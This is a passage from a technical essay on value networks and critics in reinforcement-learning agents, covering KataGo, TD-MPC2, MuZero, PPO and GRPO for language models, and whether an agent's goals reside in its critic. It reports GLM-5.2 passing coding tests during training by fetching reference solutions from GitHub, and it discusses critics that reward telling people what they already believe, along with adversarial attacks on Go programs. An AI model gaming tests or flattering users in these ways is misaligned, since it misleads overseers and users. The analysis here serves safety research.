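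For nine rounds, the second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. With enough search, the final network lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last round's adversary, which trained against this final network, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, won 81% at 512 visits.

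A test with a stated error rate could therefore have been misleading. An engineer who tested the final network against every earlier adversary would have correctly measured a failure rate of a few per cent, but that rate would not have applied to an adversary outside the test set.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. It was also vulnerable to the ring attack, as are several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn what those copies also overlook.

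These results concern networks from 2022 to May 2024. KataGo's training site has since added stronger ones, most recently in April 2026. Their greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show whether they resist new attacks, because the earlier networks were already superhuman. A July 2026 match doesn't show this either. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. In the deciding game, Shin concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

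Shin also said that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. One would expect this from a value head trained on self-play, which estimates the chance of winning against an equal opponent. A trick that works only on a weaker opponent would not raise that estimate.

### When the value network describes a different policy

In robot planning, the value network can also estimate the return of a policy that never controls the robot alone. TD-MPC2's planner looks three steps ahead and relies on a value estimate for everything after that. The estimate assumes that the agent's policy network, called the nominal policy, will choose all the later actions, but the planner runs again at every step and makes those choices itself.

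In the corridor from earlier sections, with the coin on the left, a nominal policy that always goes right has a value of 0 in every cell. Suppose the value network outputs exactly 0 everywhere, and a planner with a correct model starts in cell 2. The planner calculates that two steps to the left earn a return of 0.9, while action sequences that miss the coin earn 0, so it goes left. It gets the best possible return, although the verified values predict a return of 0.

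If the coin were four steps away, it would be beyond the planner's three-step horizon. Every sequence of three actions would score 0, so the planner would not favor going left. The learned model and its predicted rewards determine how the planner ranks outcomes within the horizon, while the value network matters for outcomes beyond it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, tested whether TD-MPC2's value network is accurate even for the nominal policy. They compared its estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the nominal policy acted alone, and averaged the results over three training runs.

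| Simulated task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2159% |

An overestimate of 2159% means the network predicted about 23 times the return that the nominal policy earned. The planner usually earns more than the nominal policy, and when it does, the error is smaller relative to the planner's return. But a tester who used the planner's return would be comparing the network with a policy it was never trained to evaluate.

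Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to how TD-MPC2 gathers data. The planner chooses the actions during training, but the value network's training targets are computed as if the nominal policy chose them. Where the planner and the nominal policy differ, the network has to extrapolate, and the planner may never collect the experience that would correct the network's errors.

They illustrate this with a graph of six states, two of which end the episode. The planner looks one step ahead and overestimates the worse end state. When it starts on the left, the rewards within that one step lead it to the better end state, worth 10. It never visits the worse one, so the error remains. When it later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state. A policy that acted greedily on the values would have gone to the overestimated state straight away and learned that it was worth less.

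They also argue that such errors accumulate over training. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the performance gap between the planner and the nominal policy, so it shows that the gap could grow but not that it must. The measured overestimates are stronger evidence, as is the success of their remedy, which trains the nominal policy to stay close to actions the planner has taken. This change needs fewer than ten lines of code and improved performance by large margins, particularly for the humanoid.

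### What the planning bound guarantees

Lin and colleagues adapt a theorem that limits how far the planner's return can fall short of V*, once training has gone on long enough. Suppose the value network is always within ε of the nominal policy's true value. With a planning horizon of H steps, this error adds at most

2γ^H(1 + γ²)ε / ((1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)²)

to the permitted loss. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, that is about 1.3 million times ε. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.00008. On three of the four tasks above, the average error was larger than the true value itself. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in practice.

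The bound has a separate term for errors in the model. With the same settings, this term is about 19,800 times ε_m, where ε_m is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε_m is 0.005, the bound allows a loss of 99 out of a possible 100, even with a perfect value network. A certificate for the value network alone therefore can't guarantee the planner's performance. This is a worst case, though, and TD-MPC2 does well on many tasks despite imperfect models.

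The coefficient on ε is large mainly because the theorem starts from accuracy for the nominal policy, which may be far from optimal. A certificate that the value network is close to V* would be more useful. With an exact model and an exact planner, looking three steps ahead is the same as acting greedily on values that two exact Bellman updates have already improved. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the earlier bound for greedy policies falls from 198ε to 194ε. Even under these ideal conditions, the planner would have to look 70 steps ahead to halve the bound.

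### One set of networks, three policies

Spieler and Behnke (2026) show in *Dream-MPC* how much the planner matters when the networks stay the same. Using trained TD-MPC2 agents, they compared three ways of choosing actions: the original planner, the nominal policy alone, and their own planner. The original planner makes 9,216 model evaluations per action because it tests hundreds of action sequences and refines them over several rounds. Their planner makes 15, starting from five sequences suggested by the nominal policy and adjusting each in the direction that raises its predicted return.

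| Benchmark | Original planner | Dream-MPC planner | Nominal policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (average score) | 657 | 433 | 367 |
| HumanoidBench (average score) | 761 | 379 | 224 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Scores varied widely between tasks, but all three scores in each row come from the same trained networks. A proof about the value network would apply equally to all three, so knowing it wouldn't help predict which score the agent would get.

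The Dream-MPC planner works better with networks from Bootstrapped MPC (BMPC), a method based on TD-MPC2 that trains the policy network to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke found that a better policy also leads to better value estimates. With BMPC's networks, their planner's average score was 20.5% higher than that of BMPC's own planner.

They also tested the planner without the policy's suggestions. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, the planner scored 531 when it started from the policy's action sequences. When it started from random sequences, the score fell to 7, even with 512 sequences and five rounds of adjustment. The policy network alone scored 458. The value network was the same throughout, but without good starting points the planner couldn't find the actions that led to high returns.

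### Models and values that are accurate only near the usual policy

MuZero's learned model predicts rewards, values and move probabilities, but isn't trained to reproduce what the agent would see. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the model predicts the results of different actions in three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The study took states from the agent's play, ran every short action sequence through the model, and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones.

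The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Errors also grew with the length of the prediction, even for the agent's usual behaviour. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the policies that the same agent learned later. Even if the search finds a better policy, such a model may not rate it as better.

He and colleagues then tested planning with the model. To isolate its contribution, they removed the value network from the search and estimated values by simulating random actions in the model. When they also replaced the trained prior with one that treated all actions equally, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. Planning with the trained prior did better than the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. The researchers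 conclude that the prior keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

During search, MuZero's value head receives internal states that the model has predicted, rather than states computed from real observations, which limits what a certificate for the value head can cover. A proof that covers only real observations leaves out most of the inputs that affect the move. Even a proof that covers all possible internal states would still need someone to define the correct value of a predicted state that corresponds to no real situation.

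The value head can fail in the same way as the model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced MuZero's model with the exact simulator and its usual search with one that ignored the prior, so the value function was the only learned part of the planner. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a budget of five simulations let the planner try each of the five actions once and take the one with the highest value. Planning this way did much worse than using the policy network alone.

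The researchers suggest that value errors are larger after actions the policy rarely takes, which the prior normally keeps the search away from. This is one case in which verifying the value head would reveal a lot, because the planner acts almost greedily on the value head's estimates. The verifier would have to test the positions that follow every available action, including actions the agent normally avoids.

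In many tasks, though, the value head has little effect on the final choice of action. Across the environments in which Hamrick and colleagues varied the search budget after training, search improved performance by only 7.4 percentage points over the policy network alone. Search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. More search could also hurt. At 625 simulations per action, the typical score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal budget. A larger budget reduces the prior's weight but also takes the search into states where the model and the value head are less reliable.

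### What else needs verifying

The formula from Grill and colleagues shows what a certificate for an AlphaZero-style agent would need. Let Δ be the gap between the highest search value and the next one, and let p be the prior of the highest-valued move. Since α is larger than any search value, every other move's share of the visits is less than λ_N P(a) / Δ. Together, the other moves get less than λ_N(1 − p) / Δ. If this bound is below one half, the highest-valued move gets most of the visits.

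In the two-move example, Δ is 0.1 and p is 0.1, so about 1,300 simulations are enough. Suppose the values in that example are the true values, and a verifier can show only that the search values are within 0.04 of them. The gap between the search values could then be as small as 0.02, and the agent would need about 32,000 simulations. If the verified bound were 0.05, the two search values could be equal, and no number of simulations would guarantee the better move. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior and the search budget as well as on the accuracy of the values.

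The answer also depends on the search rule. Frankston and Howard propose a faster search that distributes simulations according to the prior, then calculates values from the bottom of the tree up. In their example, a one-player game, going left earns 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. Their method calculates that the player will almost always choose 2 at the second step, so it goes right with a probability of 98%. A rule that averaged the two outcomes would start from the same network outputs but value going right at −0.5, and so go left. The same applies to language models that use a value network to guide their choice of words.

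If the planner uses a learned model, the verifier also has to check the model's predicted states and rewards, at least for the action sequences that the search can reach. Errors in these predictions can affect what the agent pursues as well as how skillfully it acts. AlphaZero gets the results of finished games from the rules, but TD-MPC2 uses learned reward predictions for the first three steps of each plan. If it predicted a reward for reaching the corridor's right-hand end, the agent could go there and ignore a coin on the left, even if its value network were exactly right about everything beyond the third step.

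## What is left of the critic in a trained language model?

AlphaZero and TD-MPC2 need their value networks when they act. A language model trained with PPO normally doesn't, because its developers train a value model alongside it and then release only the policy. Many other language models now go through reinforcement learning without a value model.

To apply PPO to text, engineers treat the prompt and everything written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual reward. The finished text gets a score at the last token, and each token gets a small penalty if the model now makes it much more likely than it did before training. In mathematics, the score is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that score, no penalty and no discounting,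 V^π of a half-written answer is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly.

The value model is easy to confuse with the reward model, a network that many developers train on human preferences to supply the score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains the difference. The reward model scores finished text and stays fixed while the policy trains. The value model predicts that score from every partial text, and it keeps training because the right prediction changes with the policy. If the reward model overrated flattery, an accurate value model would predict a high score for an answer that was becoming flattering. Proving the value model accurate would not reveal this problem, but testing the reward model might.

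An outside verifier may have no value model to examine. Liu, Cohen and colleagues note that developers usually discard it after training or do not release it.

### A group average instead of a critic

GRPO, the method from DeepSeek that trains no value model, has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out, which makes it very hard to credit or blame particular tokens. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the policy.

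The group average is a rough estimate of V^π, but only for the prompt, before any of the answer is written. If the true success rate is 25%, an average over eight answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The program uses this average for one update and then discards it, so a verifier has no network to test and no predictions about half-written answers to check.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. They wanted to save memory, simplify training and avoid unreliable value estimates. Alibaba trains its Qwen models with a GRPO variant called GSPO. Moonshot also subtracts an average reward when training Kimi K2, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models but returned to PPO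 with a critic for GLM-5.2 in 2026. The choices of these four companies, which all publish model weights, are weak evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their closed models.

### Why some developers train critics again

Z.ai's reason was practical, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The agentic tasks used to train GLM-5.2 were so long that the team had to cut individual attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average as GRPO requires.

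Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SAO, the critic-based method behind the model, in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They give two further reasons for using a critic instead of groups of answers. Training on a group has to wait for its slowest answer, and by then the policy has changed. A real environment may also allow only one attempt at each task. SAO therefore takes one answer per prompt and uses a value model for the baseline. The value model gets two updates for every policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because training them made it unstable.

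Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of competition mathematics problems solved.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's stricter clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| One answer per prompt, with an average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| SAO, with a trained critic | 97.3 | 74.8 |

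Most of the gain over ordinary GRPO came from the clipping. Switching to single answers and a critic added about four points, or roughly one more of AIME's 30 problems. The third row is better evidence that the critic helped, since single answers without a critic did far worse.

GLM-5.2 also shows what an accurate critic can leave out. During training, the model sometimes passed coding tests by fetching reference solutions from GitHub, and it did so more often than its predecessor. An accurate critic should have given a high value to an attempt that was about to download the solution, just as an accurate critic in the corridor left out the broken vase. The team handled the problem outside the critic, using a rule to flag suspicious tool calls and a separate language model to judge them. The system returned dummy data for the bad ones.

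A standard critic is as large as the policy, so the computing resources it needs are another obstacle to using one. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) argue that the critic can be smaller, because a small pre-trained model already represents text well. In developing their method, AsyPPO, they first paired a 0.6-billion-parameter critic with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy improved, but less than with a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic hardly helped, because the two started from the same pre-trained weights, trained on the same data and made nearly the same predictions.

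The researchers then split the answers to each prompt between the two critics, so that each critic learned from different examples, and averaged the critics' predictions. AsyPPO beat classic PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. It also used 20% less peak memory and cut about 20 seconds from a training step of roughly 800 seconds.

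AsyPPO also uses the gap between the two critics' predictions. It sets the advantage to zero in states where the critics agree most closely, on the theory that those states add little to training. To trace the critics' influence on this policy, a verifier would need to know where they disagreed as well as how accurate their average was.

Whether a critic is worth training seems to depend mainly on how much data goes into each update. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when batches were small. In mathematics, GRPO caught up once batches reached 256 to 1,024 answers, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. For agents working in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up at 2,048, although that result comes from one training run per setting. A developer with a larger computing budget may therefore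 drop the critic for reasons unrelated to safety, and a plan to verify goals through the critic would then no longer work.

The critics in these experiments also received information hidden from the policy. In the mathematics runs, this information was the reference answer and a worked solution. Like the critic in the tutoring system *EVOL*, such a critic can't run after deployment, because a user's question comes with no reference answer.

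Other researchers are changing the critic's form. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a paper on critics that generate text, finds that methods with a value model are more sample-efficient than methods without one. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains critics by classification instead of regression. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) removes the separate critic network and fits a small readout to the policy's internal states.

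### How well critics rate partial answers

Language models make critics unusually easy to check. A tester can stop an answer anywhere, have the policy finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. With 128 continuations, the standard error is at most 4.4 percentage points. Kazemnejad and colleagues built this into training with VinePPO, which samples extra continuations from intermediate points and uses their average reward as the value. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that VinePPO assigns credit better than standard PPO but takes a lot of compute as answers grow longer.

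Li and colleagues used the same kind of sampling to test ordinary critics. They estimated the true value at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 answers to mathematics problems, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true value often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. Over training, the critic got better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less and less within a single answer.

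They trace part of this to the training target. Every point in an answer has the same target, the final reward R, so the critic's squared error over an answer of T tokens splits into two terms:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)².

Here vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The second term is smallest when all the predictions are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best fit across many answers would still be the true value, so the formula alone doesn't force critics to be flat. Neighbouring partial texts also differ by only one token, so training on them changes the critic's weights in nearly the same direction.

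When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three or four well-spaced points per answer, its error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the answer. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points is not enough without good spacing.

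*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic at least gets the direction right when the chance of success rises or falls. In one answer, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. Judging by sampled continuations, its chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by almost 4. Random guessing would get the direction right 50% of the time. Across about 64 prompts and several training checkpoints, the critic's accuracy began at 50.3% and ended at 45.9%.

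Some of the true changes were so small that sampling noise could have determined their sign. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed policy, which let them exclude the noisiest comparisons. A standard critic still got only 51.2% right. Their own critic, which computes each value by summing a contribution from every token, got 53.9% right.

Yet the policy trained with the standard critic raised its average score on mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%. With γ and λ both equal to 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic acts only as a baseline and its errors cancel on average. The improvement came from the reward. The policy trained with the better critic scored higher, at 45.9%, but a policy can become much more capable even when its critic can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

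The critics that Li and colleagues studied would do increasingly well on a test of whether they can separate correct answers from wrong ones, but they would often fail a test of whether they can locate the step where an answer goes wrong. A verifier who ran only the first test could easily miss this weakness.

Even a perfect critic would not reliably detect mistakes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried using a critic's value as a measure of confidence in each step. In preliminary tests, the value did not fall at the step containing the error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic's objective of predicting the final result. If the policy usually corrects a certain kind of mistake, the true V^π barely changes when that mistake occurs.

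Sampling also reduces the need for a value network. Anyone who has the policy and can compute the reward can estimate V^π directly, which tests the deployed policy with a stated error rate. The test covers only the prompts and partial texts sampled, and it is harder to run on agents whose environment can't be reset to an earlier point. Like a certificate of a critic's accuracy for V^π, it measures only how much reward the policy gets.

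### When the value model helps choose the words

Liu, Cohen and colleagues proposed keeping the value model and using it to guide the policy's text generation. Their method, PPO-MCTS, runs a search much like AlphaZero's before every token, but considers only the k most likely next tokens under the policy.

In one example, the task was to continue the sentence "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative continuation. With search, the most likely word became "person", and the continuation was positive.

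Compared with sampling from the policy alone, the search raised the share of texts with the desired tone by 34 percentage points when the target was positive and 26 when it was negative. In a separate task, it reduced toxicity by 34%. For chatbots meant to be helpful and harmless, it raised the win rate by 5 percentage points.

The researchers also had the policy write 50 complete texts and chose the one that the value model scored highest. This improved the tone little or not at all. Both systems used the same policy and value model, so a certificate for the value model would apply equally to both, as with the planners that Spieler and Behnke compared.

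For a model deployed with this search, verifying the value model does bear on what the user reads. The certificate would have to show that the value model correctly ranks alternative next tokens, including ones the policy would rarely write, and not just that it can tell good finished answers from bad ones. Critics as flat as those Li and colleagues measured might give the search little guidance. The value model also has the same mismatch as in TD-MPC2, because it learned to predict how well the policy does without the search.

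The cut-off at k tokens also limits the certificate. If the best next token is not among the policy's k most likely, the search excludes it, even if the value model would have scored the result accurately.

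## Can a critic ever be where an agent's goals are found?

In PPO-MCTS, a value network scores possible continuations before the language model writes each token. Some alignment researchers expect future agents to run a critic on every plan they consider, and argue that such an agent's goals would be in its critic. Others argue that training with reward builds goals into the policy, whatever the critic predicts. The two sides often have different kinds of agent in mind. Experiments have found value-like signals inside policies that act without a critic.

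### Agents that score every plan

Simon Skade describes an agent of this kind in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of a series under way by December 2025. The agent is a chatbot with three parts: an actor that proposes text, a model that predicts how the user will respond, and a critic that reads the model's internal activations and outputs a score. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the text; otherwise, the actor looks for something better. People rate what the chatbot sends, and the critic learns to predict their ratings. The critic's scores also train the actor, as in PPO, but here the critic keeps running after training.

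Skade concludes that this critic determines the AI's goals. Suppose the agent in the corridor from earlier sections worked this way. The actor proposes going left or right, and a world model predicts the outcome. The critic scores the outcome as a weighted sum of two features, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. With the coin on the left, going left has features (1, 0) and going right has (0, 1). If the critic's weights are (1, 0), going left scores higher and the agent gets the coin. If they are (0, 1), the same actor and world model take the agent to the right-hand end. By contrast, replacing a PPO agent's critic after training would not change what the agent does.

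Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, assumes a similar division of labour. A thought generator proposes thoughts, including plans, and predicts what each plan would lead to. A value function then adds up positive and negative weights for the concepts active in the thought. Concepts gain weight when reward has tended to follow them. The value function therefore only has to assess whether a plan's predicted outcome is desirable, not whether the plan is feasible.

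Byrnes also assumes that the value function keeps learning while the agent is in use, so a certificate for it would be strictly valid only until the next update. Byrnes does not consider this design safe, and sees the main danger as the agent carrying out a harmful plan while every part works as designed.

Seth Herd made a related proposal in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (early 2023), that the dopamine system acts as a critic in the brain and that human preferences come largely from it. Most of the direct evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions, such as a mouse learning that food arrives three seconds after a red light. Herd extrapolates from this to abstract preferences, such as valuing freedom.

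A separate critic appeals to Herd because engineers could read and edit the system's values in one place. They might prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then increase the weights connecting the concepts that became active to the critic. Herd thinks this would be better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what internal structure produced it. But engineers would still have to work out what the concepts feeding the critic represent and which goals to give the critic. The system's values might also change once humans could no longer control it.

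Skade likewise prefers a clear critic to "a spaghetti-mess with nothing like a goal slot", but notes that current language models have no separate model, actor and critic. These language models learn to reason towards goals by starting from human text. Today's chatbots normally run without a critic, so neither Skade's argument nor Herd's applies directly to them.

### What a certificate for such a critic would leave open

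Even if a critic determines an agent's goals, proving that it predicts reward accurately doesn't show that the goals are good. Skade illustrates this with honesty. A critic might learn to give low scores to text that conflicts with what the model represents as true, or to text that conflicts with what the user believes. Skade considers the two rules about equally simple for a network to learn, but the second predicts human ratings better.

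Suppose a rater judges 100 statements, rewards those that match the rater's own beliefs, and is mistaken about five. A critic that scores statements by their truth mispredicts five of the ratings, while one that scores them by the rater's beliefs predicts them all. A test of accuracy would therefore favour the critic that makes the chatbot tell people what they already think. The designers need the fourth certificate from the corridor example, that the critic ranks outcomes as they intend. Skade doubts that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activations mean, will make such a certificate possible soon enough.

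The rest of the agent can also affect what it pursues. Skade's chatbot sends any text with a high enough score, so if many texts would pass, the actor's tendencies determine which one the user sees. Even if the critic's scores were all correct, an actor could learn to propose high-scoring text that favours some other aim. Comparing many proposals and sending the best would give the critic more influence, but, as with PPO-MCTS, only over text that the actor proposed.

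The problem is more serious if the critic learns to rely on an evaluation made by the world model. Suppose the corridor's world model computes a third feature, "this plan serves my goals", and plans with that feature have usually earned reward. The critic might learn to give this feature a weight of 1 and the coin and wall features weights of 0. A verifier could then know the critic's weights exactly and still not know where the agent would go, because that would depend on what the world model represents as the agent's goals.

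Byrnes answers that reward anchors even this kind of concept. If a feature predicts reward and none arrives, learning lowers its weight, so a goal with no connection to past rewards shouldn't keep much influence. But a frozen critic would keep the mistaken weight, and a critic that is still learning would correct it only after the agent has acted.

### The case for looking in the policy

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes what an agent does but does not usually become what the agent wants. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He predicts that training will not generally produce such agents.

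Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may eventually learn that pressing the button causes an update. But training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

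Turner argues that training selects agents for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects them for earning high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects.

The same reasoning applies to PPO's critic, because no step in training copies the critic's ranking of outcomes into the actor. Consistent with this, the CoinRun actor walked past the place to which its critic assigned the highest value.

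A reader of Herd's essay made a similar point about people. Heroin would strongly excite the brain's reward system, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. The reader argued that this aversion is stored in the actor because of the person's history, so someone who examined only the reward circuitry would miss it. Herd replied that a person deciding whether to take heroin also predicts withdrawal and a ruined life, and that the critic gives those outcomes very low ratings.

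By the end of the exchange they nearly agreed. Herd accepted that the actor controls much of behaviour, but said it does so as the critic trained it to, and concluded that "the critic is in charge, minus generalization errors". That exception is a large one for someone trying to verify a goal, because goal misgeneralisation is a generalisation error.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, with algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the algorithm doesn't give the agent a model of its environment to plan with. The essay treats value iteration differently. That method repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of values, and the agent then acts greedily on the result. Turner accepts that such an agent would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but objects that the guarantee behind value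 iteration doesn't carry over to real agents, which can't safely try every action.

### Policies that learned to plan

Model-free training can nevertheless produce a policy that evaluates its options as it acts. Suppose a bandit has two arms, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time, and the left arm is the better one in 99% of episodes. A policy without memory would do best by always choosing left. A policy that receives its earlier actions and rewards can learn to respond to them. Each pull of the left arm without a payout divides the odds that it is the better arm by four, so they fall from 99 to about 25, 6, 1.5 and then 0.4. A policy that tracked these odds would switch arms after four such pulls in a row, with no change to its weights. PPO could train this policy even though PPO itself doesn't calculate the odds.

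*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of learned planning in a harder task, Sokoban. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in an internal memory. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict how the agent would later move across each square and push boxes off it. Together, the predictions formed routes, and in some cases the agent seemed to drop a blocked route and form another. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

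To test whether these plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's memory, adding the probe's signal for "never" to squares on the short route and a signal for the required direction at the start of the long one. Editing the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels that tested its own route and push a box the long way in 80.6% of levels that tested the box's route. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively.

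The represented plans therefore influence what the agent does. But the edits changed the plans directly, so they don't show how the agent rates plans or whether those ratings match its critic's.

Other researchers looked for the ratings. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had found that a similar network contains a plan, which predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced how that network builds its plan. Groups of units, called path channels, each represent moving in one direction from each square. Paths grow outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

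Editing the path channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 88% of the cases tested. Erasing the memory held in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers consider the strength of a path's activation similar to a Q estimate, because it helps determine which path the agent follows.

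This internal estimate doesn't match the training reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a correct Q estimate would be lower for a longer route, but the activations don't fall with a route's length. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the first complete route tends to suppress the others.

The researchers used this to make the agent choose badly. They gave it a box with two routes, of lengths 7 and 13, and set its initial memory to contain all but the last two squares of each route. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. If each extra push takes one step, the longer route earns 0.6 less reward. That difference is small compared with the 10 for finishing a level,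 but the network's ratings don't include it.

The trained critic may account for the penalty on each step. This critic is a value head that helped train the policy but doesn't choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would let it estimate how many steps remain. If they are right, the critic and the planner use the same activations but evaluate routes differently. A verifier could correctly prove that the critic subtracts a penalty for each step, then wrongly conclude that the agent compares routes by that penalty.

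Reading the planner's own ratings would also miss the agent's preference for short routes, which comes from how fast paths grow. The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning, yet even in this small network that preference is not stored as a value.

The planner also took shape early in training, when the critic may have been very different from the final one. The mechanism by which competing routes suppress each other had its basic structure after 19 million of 2 billion training steps (less than 1%), though it continued to strengthen.

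The researchers found similar channels and path-growing mechanisms in four more training runs, although the suppression pattern was clear in most of the networks but not all. These results all come from one network design and one game. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in a simple version of Pac-Man.

### Value signals inside language models

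There is also a theoretical reason to look for value signals in language models. In a standard theory of reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, the best policy satisfies

log π*(a | s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ,

where τ sets how random the policy is, and Q* and V* here include the bonus. A policy that acts well therefore carries some information about values. But if two actions have Q* values of 3 and 1 and τ is 1, the policy chooses the first 88% of the time, exactly as it would if the values were 103 and 101. The policy's choices reveal the difference between the values but not their level, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it represents V as well.

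Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether the model's answer would be correct. When they removed the inputs that mattered least, the predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call these remaining inputs value neurons.

To test whether the model needs these value neurons, they set the activations of the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, averaged over four layers, fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. The table shows the results on five sets of questions when they zeroed value neurons in one of those layers.

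| Questions | Skill tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

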